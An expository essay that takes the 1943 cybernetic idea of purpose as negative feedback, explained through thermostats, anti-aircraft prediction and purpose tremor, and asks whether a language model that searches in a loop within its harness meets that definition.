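# Negative feedback as a test of purpose, applied to language models that search

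## What are negative feedback and a tool-using language model?

Negative feedback is a form of control in which a system measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce that distance. Thermostats, cruise control and the body's temperature regulation all work this way. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that scientists could study purpose as observable behaviour, and they linked purpose to negative feedback. Under the feedback test, which follows from their proposal, behaviour is purposive, or directed at a goal, if negative feedback toward that goal controls it.

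Some language models can now use a search engine. Such a model sends a query, receives the results, and sends a different query, sometimes for several rounds, before it answers. This looks a good deal like a person hunting for something, which is a reason to apply the negative feedback test. Whether the resemblance means anything depends on how negative feedback and the model work. Negative feedback is easier to explain first, using a heater as the example.

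### A heater with a target

Someone sets a living-room thermostat to 20 degrees. That temperature is the goal state, the condition that the system's corrections tend to bring about or maintain. A thermometer measures the room at 15 degrees. The difference between the present state and the goal state, 5 degrees, is the error. The error switches on the heater (the action), and the room warms (the effect). As the thermometer registers the change, the error shrinks, and when it reaches zero the heater switches off. The cycle depends on measuring the effect of each action. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a textbook on feedback, describes this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control.

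An open window is what engineers call a disturbance, a change that would move the system away from its goal state if the system did not compensate. The thermostat works without a window sensor because a draught, a cold night and an open window all lower its reading, and it responds to each in the same way. *Goal-directedness*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's encyclopedia of cybernetics (the science of control and communication in machines and living things), calls a room with a thermostat "the classic simple example".

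An ordinary thermostat is either on or off. A finer controller acts in proportion to the error, so a room 5 degrees too cold gets five times as much heat as a room 1 degree too cold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write this rule as *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*) in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which urges builders of AI agents to take up cybernetics. The action *u* is the target *r* minus the measured output *y*, multiplied by a number *K* that engineers call the gain.

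The size of the gain matters a great deal, and a few lines of arithmetic show why. Suppose the controller acts once every ten minutes, each action changes the room's temperature by *k* times the error, and no heat leaks out. Suppose also that the unit can cool as well as heat. Then

next error = (1 − *k*) × present error.

The room starts at 15 degrees, 5 below the target. A positive error means the room is too cold, and a negative error means it is too hot.

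| Gain | Start | After 1 action | After 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| *k* = 2.5 | 5 | −7.5 | 11.25 |
| *k* = −0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

With *k* = 0.5, each action removes half of the remaining error, and the room temperature approaches 20 degrees. This is negative feedback because the measured error drives actions that reduce it.

With *k* = 2.5, the controller corrects in the right direction but far too strongly. The room goes from 15 degrees to 27.5, then down to 8.75, and each swing is wider than the one before. Engineers still class this as negative feedback because every correction is toward the target, even though it overshoots and leaves the room further away on the other side.

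With *k* = −0.5, the unit is wired backwards. When the room is too cold, the unit cools it, and the colder the room gets, the harder the unit cools. This is positive feedback, a loop in which a deviation causes actions that enlarge it.

After two actions, the over-strong controller and the backwards one have both brought the room to exactly 8.75 degrees. Someone who saw only this temperature could not tell the controllers apart, and might doubt that either one's behavior depended on the 20-degree target. The earlier temperatures distinguish them, because the over-strong controller pushed the room past 20 degrees and then back below it, while the backwards controller moved it further from 20 with each action.

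In this simple room the error shrinks whenever *k* lies between 0 and 2. At *k* = 1 a single action removes it, and between 1 and 2 the room overshoots by less each time until it settles. At 0 or 2 the error stays the same size, and outside that range it grows. A badly chosen gain can also make the error grow in real systems, which have delays and noise, and FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback. In MIT's *6.01 Intro to EECS I Lecture 4* (2019), a robot drives toward a set distance from a wall under the same kind of rule. In MIT OpenCourseWare's exercise *Wall Finder Gains* (2011), students find one gain that brings the robot smoothly into place, one that makes it oscillate and then settle, and one that makes it oscillate ever more widely.

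### The same heater on a timer

Suppose a heater has no thermostat and a timer runs it for an hour every morning. This is open-loop control, because the heater acts without information about the effects of its earlier actions. A thermostat closes the loop by feeding that information back.

Open-loop control can work well. edX's *Notes Set 2* (2016), from a course on control, describes a robot that starts eleven metres from a wall and has to stop one metre from it. One method is to calculate how long the robot takes to travel ten metres and have a timer cut the motor after that time. If the floor and the battery are as expected, the robot stops where it should, and an observer cannot tell whether it used a sensor or a clock. If the battery is low, the timed robot stops short, while a robot that keeps measuring its distance from the wall drives a little longer. An observer therefore learns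 little from one successful run about whether a loop is closed, but can find out by disturbing the system and watching whether its actions change to compensate.

### A text predictor and its harness

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a language model as a function. It takes a finite sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a sentence, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. Training sets the function's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, and an ordinary search doesn't change them.

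A model's context is the text it can read at a given step. It includes the user's question, whatever the model has already written, and any material that other software has added. Here, "read" means that the text is part of the input from which the function computes the next token.

If a model on its own writes "search for Claude Shannon", no search happens. Searching also requires a tool call and a harness. A tool call is text, such as a search query, that the model writes in an agreed format and a program executes. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and decides what enters its context. In *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness detects the call, has it run, and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's response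 and the result. It repeats this until the model responds without a tool call.

The model's parameters stay fixed during this process, so the first search can affect the second only through the context. The harness therefore has a lot of influence, since it may trim old tool results or replace a long history with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* covers both techniques. Once a result is completely gone from the context, it can no longer affect what the model does.

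### One turn of a search loop

Suppose a user asks where Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The search might go like this.

1. The context holds the question and a description of the search tool. The model writes a tool call with the query "Shannon birthplace".
2. The harness has the search run and adds the results to the context. They concern the River Shannon in Ireland.
3. The model now computes its next tokens from a context that contains both the question and some pages about a river. It writes a new call: "claude shannon birth date".
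4. The harness adds the new results, among them an encyclopedia article on the mathematician Claude Shannon.
5. The model writes an answer, Petoskey, Michigan. The response contains no tool call, so the harness stops and passes it to the user.

The false start is invented, but the second query and the answer come from the sample output in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, where the model searches only once.

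A search loop is this kind of repeated searching and reading, in which the model chooses each query after earlier results have entered its context. It too has an open-loop counterpart, such as a program that sends three queries fixed in advance, pastes all the results into the context and has the model answer once. That program might well find Petoskey, but if all three queries returned results about the river, it would not send a fourth.

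Yao, Zhao and colleagues published an early form of the loop in *ReAct* (2022). They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples written by people and three commands for use on Wikipedia. One command fetched the first five sentences of an entry, or five similar titles if the entry didn't exist. Another found the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and the last ended the task with an answer. Between commands the model wrote short passages of reasoning, which the paper calls thoughts. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it stays in the context and so can affect what comes next. Some thoughts corrected the search. When a page lacked the fact it needed, the model would write that it could look up something else. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search commands weak to force the model to reason explicitly about how to find information.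 They name two forerunners: WebGPT (2021), a model that browsed the web to answer questions, and Inner Monologue (2022), which fed reports of a robot's surroundings back to the language model planning its actions.

The search products of 2026 run the same loop with much stronger models. OpenAI tells developers that a reasoning model such as GPT-6.2 Astra "can refine its searches as it reads results". The model can search, open a page or look for a phrase within one, and a long request may take several minutes. Claude's loop runs on Anthropic's servers, where the model searches, reads and either searches again or answers, up to a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic says that Claude typically needs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for some comparisons. In newer versions, the model can also write code that filters the results before they reach its context.

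Some recent systems don't strictly alternate between one search and one reading. *OpenSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of the same name that lets a model write a short program to run a batch of searches at once, merge the findings and return selected passages. Independent queries within a batch are open loop with respect to one another, because the model writes them all before any result comes back. The loop closes between batches, when the model has the passages in its context and either answers or writes another program. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of feedback, since thirty queries in one batch give the model only one chance to change course.

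The heater's vocabulary fits all of this fairly well, but not exactly. For Wang and colleagues, the context is the state of the system, the model is the regulator, and the tool result is the feedback signal. However, the harness can add a result to the context without the next query depending on it in any useful way. Wang and colleagues call this failure "feedback blindness", the tendency of a model to produce its earlier plan again as if the result had never arrived. Yao and colleagues report runs in which their model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. The heater's rule also computes an error by subtracting the measurement from the target. The equation that Wang and colleagues give for an agent has no such subtraction, and the next action depends only on the context. The agent has no instrument that measures how far a page about an Irish river is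 from answering where a mathematician was born.

The heater easily passes the feedback test, which is a problem for anyone who thinks purpose requires more than a thermostat has. The searching model is harder to classify. Its second query was better than its first, and it had the first result in its context when it wrote the second. Does using the last result to choose the next query make the behaviour purposive?

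## What did the 1943 paper say makes behaviour purposive?

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which came out of work on shooting down aircraft, defines purposeful behaviour and negative feedback separately. The text allows two readings of how the definitions fit together, and whether a searching model's use of its last result makes its behaviour purposive depends partly on which reading is adopted.

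### The anti-aircraft predictor

Early in the Second World War, a shell could take as long as 20 seconds to reach the height of an enemy plane, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener and Bigelow, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to build a machine that would predict this position from the plane's path so far. Wiener (1948) writes in *Cybernetics* that they thought this was possible because a pilot who turns too sharply blacks out or breaks the plane, and because under fire most pilots fall back on what they have practised.

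The project failed as a weapon. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a thesis on the history of cybernetics, reports that on recordings of two flights, the machine did barely better than a simpler one from Bell Laboratories on one and slightly worse on the other. Wiener and Bigelow did not recommend building it, but they kept their view of the pilot as a servomechanism, a machine that corrects its own errors. They had come to this view because the pilot seemed to respond more strongly the further the plane was from doing what was wanted, which is the same proportional rule that the finer heater follows.

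Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, contributed the medical expertise. Wiener knew him from monthly dinners at which someone read a paper on scientific method and the others criticized it in detail. In May 1942 Rosenblueth presented the three men's ideas at a small meeting in New York, and the paper appeared in January 1943.

The paper's title included "teleology", a word that scientists of the time mostly avoided. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends, or purposes, of things. By the 1940s, as Malapi-Nelson recounts, the Scientific Revolution, logical positivism and behaviourist psychology had each helped drive such explanations out of science. Saying that a plant bends in order to reach the light seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier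 one.

### Inputs and outputs

Rosenblueth and his co-authors studied purpose with a method they call behavioristic. They pick out an object and examine its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to the input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. They leave out the object's internal structure, which they regard as the subject of a different kind of study.

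This lets them ask the same questions about a torpedo and a cat. They accept that the two differ inside, and the paper discusses such differences at some length. Organisms, for instance, consist largely of proteins and other colloids, while machines are largely metal. But they hold that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, even if some narrow ones are not. For example, no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known animal rolls on wheels.

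The 1943 paper defines "behaviour" as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by this definition a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. Rosenblueth and colleagues also thought the term was too broad to be useful on its own, so they classified kinds of behaviour.

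### The classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its own output, though it may have stored that energy earlier. A thrown ball is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls energy that stays in the air around it.

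The 1943 paper classes active behaviour as either purposeful or random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition that brings the object into a "definite correlation" with some other object or event, either in space or in time, as when a torpedo hits a ship.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the idea that all machines are purposeful. The designers of a roulette wheel wanted it to have no goal. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but the same person could fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how the gun works. The paper does call some machines "intrinsically purposeful", such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A designer's or user's purpose is therefore not enough to make a machine's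 behaviour purposeful.

Rosenblueth and colleagues further divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, a word they reserve for negative feedback, not the positive kind engineers knew from amplifiers. Behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. One of their examples of non-teleological behaviour is a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp although it cannot detect light.

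Teleological behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba moves toward whatever attracts it and apparently does not anticipate where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward the place where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat forecasts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. The anti-aircraft gunner, like the stone-thrower, had to predict two paths, but his shell took 20 seconds to reach the target.

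Prediction also depends on the senses, because it requires information about time and at least one dimension of space. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, the authors argue, because smell tells it only how far away the source is. Internal organisation also limits prediction. The authors suppose that a rat or a dog cannot make predictions of the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They report no experiments on this.

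Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledge that their classification is somewhat arbitrary. Each division picks out behaviour with one interesting feature and groups together everything that lacks it, however varied. They could equally have sorted behaviour by whether output is proportional to input. They chose these divisions partly because they highlight prediction, and partly to show that purpose and teleology, "although rather discredited at present", were still important.

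### What "may be interpreted" leaves open

The definition of purposeful behaviour is the weakest point in the scheme. An imaginative observer can interpret a river as heading for the sea, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". It keeps the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink selects a purpose, and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. The paper calls this a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. It argues that physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement because stimulating the motor region of the brain sets off the output pathways but not a purpose.

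This argument is reasonable for people, but it is odd in a paper that has just ruled out looking inside, because a person's awareness of choosing is not an output and a torpedo cannot report any such awareness.

For machines, then, feedback has to be the main test of purpose. On its last page, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" restricts "teleological" to purposeful reactions that the error controls, and claims that this makes the term more precise. It does, since anyone can check whether a torpedo's steering changes when the ship changes course. But the paper defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone still has to interpret a state as the purpose. The vagueness has moved from whether there is a goal to which state is the goal. This causes little trouble with a torpedo, but more with a system whose goal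 nobody can identify.

### Does all purpose require feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. But in the paragraph that introduces this class, they write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", which, taken literally, would leave the class empty.

On a weak reading, the classification is right but the sentence is loosely worded. Negative feedback then distinguishes one kind of purposeful behaviour from others, and the machine aimed blindly at the lamp has a purpose without being teleological. Taylor, whose objections Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the year he published them, understood the terms this way. He noted that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves "teleological" for purposeful objects controlled by negative feedback.

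On a strong reading, the sentence is right, so behaviour without negative feedback has no purpose and the blind machine only looks purposeful. Falk (1981) later defended a similar view in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, that the concept of negative feedback explicates purposiveness.

Both readings count behaviour as purposive *if* negative feedback toward a goal controls it, and the feedback test needs no more than that. The strong reading adds "only if", which matters when a system fails the test, as the open-loop program with its three fixed queries does. The strong reading implies that the program's behaviour is not purposive, while on the weak reading the missing feedback shows only that the behaviour is not teleological, and it might still be purposeful.

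The paper's wording suggests a way to reconcile the sentence with the classification. The paper justifies the sentence by arguing that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", but it defines the non-feedback class by the absence of such signals "in the course of the behavior". A snake that sees a frog and then strikes too fast to adjust gets a signal before the strike but none during it, so both statements could be true.

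This doesn't quite work, because a look beforehand gives only open-loop control with a good first measurement. It isn't feedback in the sense just defined, since no information about the movement's effect comes back to alter the movement. The blind machine doesn't get even the first look. The person who aimed it received any signal that came from the lamp, so the machine meets the requirement only if the aiming counts as part of its behaviour.

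The weak reading fits the text better. It is consistent with the classification, the examples and the closing definition, and requires us to discount only one sentence, which is hedged with "may be considered".

Neither reading specifies where a behaviour begins and ends. A gunner who fires an ordinary shell cannot correct its flight, so the shot has no feedback. If the gunner watches where each shell bursts and adjusts the next shot, the series forms a closed loop, although each shot is still open-loop. The paper has no rule for how long a stretch of activity counts as one behaviour, so the same gunner can fall into either class.

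### Causes that come first

In the paper's closing pages, Rosenblueth and colleagues write that purposefulness, as they define it, "is quite independent of causality, initial or final". They blame teleology's bad name chiefly on definitions that put the cause later than its effect, and regret that scientists rejected the study of purpose along with that idea. This contradicts Malapi-Nelson's description of the paper as an attempt to revive the final cause, Aristotle's term for the end for which something happens.

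A torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship's engines shows how behaviour can be purposive without being caused by future events. The noise that reaches the torpedo now turns its rudder a moment later. The collision doesn't cause these turns, which have the same explanation even if the ship escapes or the torpedo runs out of fuel. The torpedo seems drawn to a future event because it keeps measuring the noise and turns when the ship turns.

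Prediction also depends on information about the past. The cat runs to a place the mouse has not yet reached, but it forecasts that place from where the mouse was and how it was moving. Wiener makes the same point about the anti-aircraft machine, which could forecast a path only by performing some operation on the earlier part of that path.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats teleology as compatible with determinism. A fully deterministic machine can be teleological, like a torpedo, or not, like a clock. The paper calls further discussion of causality beyond its scope, so it offers no theory of why explanations by purpose are any good.

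### The trembling hand

Wiener and Bigelow knew that feedback could be too strong. A ship's steering engine that corrects too abruptly can break into wild oscillation. If voluntary movement also works by feedback, some people's movements ought to fail in the same way. So they asked Rosenblueth whether there was any condition in which a patient trying to pick up a pencil, for example, overshoots and begins to swing uncontrollably. He answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

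The 1943 paper compares a patient who has trouble controlling movement with a machine that is supposed to hit a moving light. When the light moves, the machine overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The patient shows no obvious trouble at rest. But when the patient carries a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills.

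Rosenblueth and colleagues explain that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. The temperature in the room with a gain of 2.5 also swung more and more widely, although each correction pointed toward 20 degrees. These descriptions are compatible because a correction can point the right way when the controller measures the error, yet arrive so late, or be so large, that it adds to the next swing.

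The tremor is stronger evidence because Wiener and Bigelow asked whether such a symptom existed before they knew that it did. Wiener called the answer "a most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis about at least some voluntary activity. He also contrasted the tremor with two other conditions. In tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that damages the nerves reporting the position of the limbs, the feedback itself is defective, and patients cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or another sense makes up for the loss. In Parkinson's disease, the tremor is most typical at rest and often eases during a deliberate task, so it probably has a different origin. This evidence does not establish that the cerebellum's main job is to regulate feedback. The authors only "venture to suggest" that it is, based on a vivid analogy, and similar oscillations can have different causes.

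"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the patient who spills the water as failing to fulfil a purpose, and never suggests that the patient has none. On this account, a system can have a goal, correct toward it, and end up further away.

### Before and after 1943

Little of the engineering was new. Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that engineers had used negative feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. He says cybernetics began with the decision to apply the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

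Even that move had a precedent in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), where the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry described what he called complementary adjustment, in which a system's response varies with a disturbance so that the two always add up to the same result. A house with a thermostat and a steam engine with a governor both qualify, because each responds in a way that offsets the disturbance. A candle flame doesn't qualify, because it regains its shape after a gust of wind without having done anything to counteract the gust. Perry argued that it makes no difference that people designed the thermostat and the governor, since how a mechanism works is a separate matter from how it came about.

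Perry also distinguished holding a state steady from approaching one for the first time, as a growing organism does, and from acting in advance, as a bird does when it flies south before the winter. The 1943 paper made many of the same points 26 years later, but Perry did not draw its conclusion. He thought it would not be nonsense to use the language of purpose for a thermostat, but preferred to keep it for adjustment that is plastic, or modifiable. In a thermostat, he reasoned, the response follows from the disturbance and a fixed rule. The response produces the result but does not occur because of it. He did not think the choice of word mattered much, writing, "The important thing is to distinguish principles, and not to label them."

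The goals in the 1943 paper are final conditions that an object reaches, such as hitting a ship. Thermostats, now the standard example, do not appear in it. Wiener introduced the thermostat and the governor in 1948, along with the body's regulation of its temperature and blood chemistry, and he grouped voluntary movement with these. This widened the idea to include maintaining a state as well as reaching one.

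He also added the mathematics that the paper lacked. In his simplest diagram, a motor multiplies whatever it receives by *A*. The system feeds back a share λ of the motor's output and subtracts it from the command *X*. The output is then

output = *AX* / (1 + λ*A*).

For a steady signal, *A* and λ can be ordinary numbers. If *A* is 9 and λ is 1, the output is 0.9*X*. If a heavier load cuts *A* to 6, the output falls to about 0.86*X*, a loss of roughly 5 per cent. Without feedback it would have fallen by a third. Feedback therefore makes performance less dependent on the load, which Wiener saw as its benefit. He also worked out that if the motor only passes the signal on after a delay, feedback becomes dangerous when λ is above 1, because each swing is then larger than the last.

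*Cybernetics* also describes feedback that is less like a heater's. A driver on an icy road gives the wheel small, quick turns to find out how slippery the surface is, keeping them too slight to cause a serious skid. Wiener calls this control by informative feedback. The driver learns how to steer from the small turns, even though they don't bring the car closer to its destination. A first search query is arguably more like these turns than like a burst of heat.

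The definition of negative feedback remained rather loose. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics of the 1943 paper had mainly attacked its behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had offered a stricter criterion in 1956, in a passage that Malapi-Nelson quotes. Suppose a system is moved slightly away from its equilibrium and the change travels around the loop. The feedback is negative if what comes back, added to the original displacement, reduces it.

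The over-strong heater fails Ashby's criterion because its first correction left the room further from 20 degrees than before. It still passes Wiener's, since he calls feedback negative when it tends to oppose what the system is already doing.

Ashby's criterion also doesn't refer to a goal. An observer can find an equilibrium by disturbing a system and watching what happens, without interpreting any state as the system's purpose. Replacing goals with stability removes the vagueness in the 1943 definition, but many stable things have no obvious purpose.

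## Does a model that searches and corrects its course meet the 1943 definition?

A model that searches and corrects its course can meet the 1943 definition if two conditions hold. The behaving object must be the model together with its harness, over the whole of one response. Control by the remaining error must also be enough, because the answer being sought sends the model no signals during the search. The 1943 paper leaves the choice of object open, and most of its text supports treating control by error as enough. We can't tell from the definition whether any particular model works this way.

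### What is the behaving object?

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study" but give no rule for choosing it. The choice is easy for a torpedo, which has a casing, but a language model could be several different objects.

The parameters are the least promising choice, since they produce no output until software runs them.

A single computation of the next token has an input (the context) and an output (the probabilities), but it ends before its output has any effect. Whatever comparisons it makes internally, it can't receive information about the result of an action, so it is open-loop, like a snake's strike. Someone who studied only single computations would never find feedback, no matter how well the whole system searched.

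The better choice of object is the model running inside its harness, from the user's question to the final message. Bolin (2026) calls this stretch a turn in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of how OpenAI's coding agent works. One turn can contain many rounds of tool calls. Queries go out across the object's boundary and results come back in. The search engine has to stay outside that boundary, because otherwise its results would be internal events, which the 1943 method ignores.

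This object is held together mostly by text. Codex's requests are stateless, meaning the server running the model doesn't have to remember anything between them, so the harness sends the history again each time. Bolin also lists switching models mid-conversation among the things that slow Codex down, so a different set of parameters can take over a half-finished job. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He is interested in whether language models have minds, but the same boundary suits a study of behaviour.

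In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the model open-loop and the harness the controller, because the model receives only what the harness puts in its context and retains nothing else between steps. They conclude that adaptation and error recovery are properties of the harness.

Their evidence that harnesses matter is strong. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in one harness and 55.4 per cent in another, while six leading models in a single harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. But their conclusion goes too far. When a harness only appends search results to the context, the model chooses the next query, and no such harness could correct the search if the model ignored the results. Since the loop needs both the model and the harness, it makes sense to treat them as one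 object. Wiener took a similar view of the nervous system, describing some of its activities as circular processes that leave through the muscles and return through the senses.

### Energy and a final condition

Active behaviour requires the object to supply the energy for its own output. A user's question starts a search, but electricity powers it. The server draws that electricity from the grid as it works, so a strict reading of the 1943 wording would make it passive, along with any plug-in heater. Counting the power supply as part of the object solves this problem, which is minor in any case. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that considerations of energy were "immaterial" and that what went around the circuit was information.

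The final condition is harder. Every turn ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, which Bolin describes as a termination state. But a model that gives up or answers wrongly also reaches that state, so it can't be the goal. A more plausible goal is a state where the context holds evidence for an answer that meets the question's conditions, and the final message gives that answer. Other descriptions of the goal are possible, and the choice between them matters a good deal, but this one is enough to apply the definition.

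Such a state only just meets the 1943 definition's requirement of a "definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. When the right page arrives, a copy of its text is stored in a computer's memory, which is a fact about space, but it is the right page because it fits a description. Taylor objected to the word "correlation" and to the idea of a system reaching a final condition, and Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper.

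Applying the definition to a search requires widening "correlation" to include the match between a text and a set of conditions. This changes the wording, but Wiener made a comparable change when he included thermostats, which don't make physical contact with a target.

### An invented search with four conditions

Suppose a user asks which lighthouse stands on an island, was first lit before 1850, has red and white stripes, and once had a woman as its keeper. The search and lighthouses below are invented.

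| Step | Query | Result | Unmet conditions | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red white striped lighthouse before 1850 | Arden Point: striped, first lit in 1831, on the mainland, only men as keepers | island; woman keeper | striped island lighthouse woman keeper |
| 2 | striped island lighthouse woman keeper | Corrow Island: striped, on an island, a woman keeper in the 1880s, first lit in 1868 | lit before 1850 | striped island lighthouse woman keeper 1830s 1840s |
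| 3 | striped island lighthouse woman keeper 1830s 1840s | Skell Rock: striped, on an island, first lit in 1843, a woman keeper in the 1850s | none | none; the model answers "Skell Rock" |

The error is the set of conditions that no candidate has yet met together. It contains four conditions before the search, then two, then one, then none. The sign of the heater's error is enough to choose between heating and cooling, but to write its next query the model needs to know which conditions are unmet, not just how many. After the first query, these are an island location and a woman keeper, and the second query includes both. A correction can also drop a condition. The second query left out the date, which is the condition Corrow Island fails.

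Counting missed conditions is only one way to measure how far the model is from its goal. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), experts divided 739 questions into separate aspects, 3.74 per question on average, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Suppose someone rates the lighthouse's date 5, the stripes and the island 2 each, and the woman keeper 1. Arden Point then misses two conditions worth 3 points out of 10, and Corrow Island misses one worth 5. The second step therefore brought the model closer to its goal if the conditions are counted equally, but further away if they are weighted by importance.

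Neither measure is entirely satisfactory for a question with one right answer, because Corrow Island is the wrong lighthouse and can't be partly right. The 1943 definition of error doesn't say how to measure the distance from the goal, though metres are adequate for a torpedo.

The 1943 paper also describes signals as "used to restrict outputs which would otherwise go beyond the goal". For a model that searches, going beyond the goal would mean continuing to search when it already has enough information. In *AgentLoop*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found many cases of this. On one set of tasks, about half of the model calls in the AutoGen framework added little or nothing useful by their measure, compared with about a sixth in LangGraph.

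In the lighthouse search, an empty list of unmet conditions would be a good reason to stop, but it may not be the actual reason. Zheng and colleagues point out that agents often stop because they have used up a fixed budget or reached the end of a set workflow. A limit of three searches would end the run at the same point.

### The same question without a loop

If the harness offers no search tool and the model writes "Skell Rock" from memory, the run is still active, and an observer could reasonably interpret it as directed at a goal, since the question sets the same four conditions. But it fails the feedback clause, because no report would have come back to correct the model if it had written "Arden Point" instead. The run resembles the 1943 machine aimed at a lamp it cannot detect. A model that drafts and rejects several candidates in its own reasoning before it answers is harder to classify.

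A fixed pipeline with one search comes closer to meeting the definition. A program sends the user's question to the search engine unchanged, pastes the results into the context and has the model answer once. If Skell Rock is among the results, the answer may well be right. If only Arden Point comes back, a good model might write that Arden Point meets two of the conditions and fails the other two. The model has then measured the error, but it can't search again to reduce it.

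The pipeline therefore also fails the feedback clause, though it gets one signal before it acts, like the snake that sees the frog and then strikes. A one-shot design has no later action for the result to correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises builders to interleave reasoning with tool calls because this self-corrects more robustly than one-shot designs do.

Neither of these runs is purposeful under the strong reading of the 1943 paper, which holds that all purpose requires feedback. Both may be purposeful under the weak reading without being teleological. Under either reading, the same model with the same parameters can be teleological in one harness and not in another, even if it gives the same answer in both.

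Some designs let feedback control only part of the search. Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents under two rules. One required exactly one, two or three rounds of searching, and the other let the agent stop when it judged the evidence sufficient. With three compulsory rounds, a model can still base its third query on the second result, so feedback may control where it looks, but it doesn't control when the search ends. When the agent may stop early, feedback can control both.

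### Does the answer send any signals?

The model receives no signal from the Skell Rock lighthouse comparable to the noise a torpedo picks up from its target. Until the third search, its context contains nothing about Skell Rock, and the pages in it are about other lighthouses.

This is the main difficulty in applying the 1943 definition to search. Read literally, the definition excludes search, because Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as teleological only if "signals from the goal" modify it on the way, and the model receives no signal from Skell Rock until all it has left to do is answer.

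Mentions and links between web pages could serve as fainter signals for someone who wanted to keep the literal reading. If the page about Corrow Island had mentioned an older striped tower at Skell Rock, the model would have had something like a scent to follow, and the 1943 paper accepts a scent as input to a bloodhound. Many real searches do follow links from page to page. But the lighthouse search found no such mention or link, and it would be strange if a search were purposive only when somebody had happened to add the right one.

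The paper also describes feedback as control by the "margin of error", and its closing definition relies on the error alone. On this reading, the system needs a standard, a report of its present state and a way to compare them, but it doesn't need to receive anything from the goal.

Wiener's later examples make sense only on the error reading. In a ship's steering engine, the wheel sets a position for the tiller, and the engine works to remove the difference between that position and the tiller's actual one, though the set position itself sends no signal. When someone reaches for a pencil, the nervous system needs a report of how far they are from having picked it up, and Wiener says this report comes more often from the muscles and joints than from the eyes. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* adapts Wiener's diagram to a car's cruise control, in which a comparator receives the actual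 speed from a sensor and the desired speed as a separate input.

A literal reading would rule out cruise control and also the thermostat, because a temperature the room hasn't reached emits no signals. This is a better argument for the error reading than the fact that most later readers adopt it. Pickering and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) both describe the 1943 idea as reducing the gap between a current state and an intended or target one.

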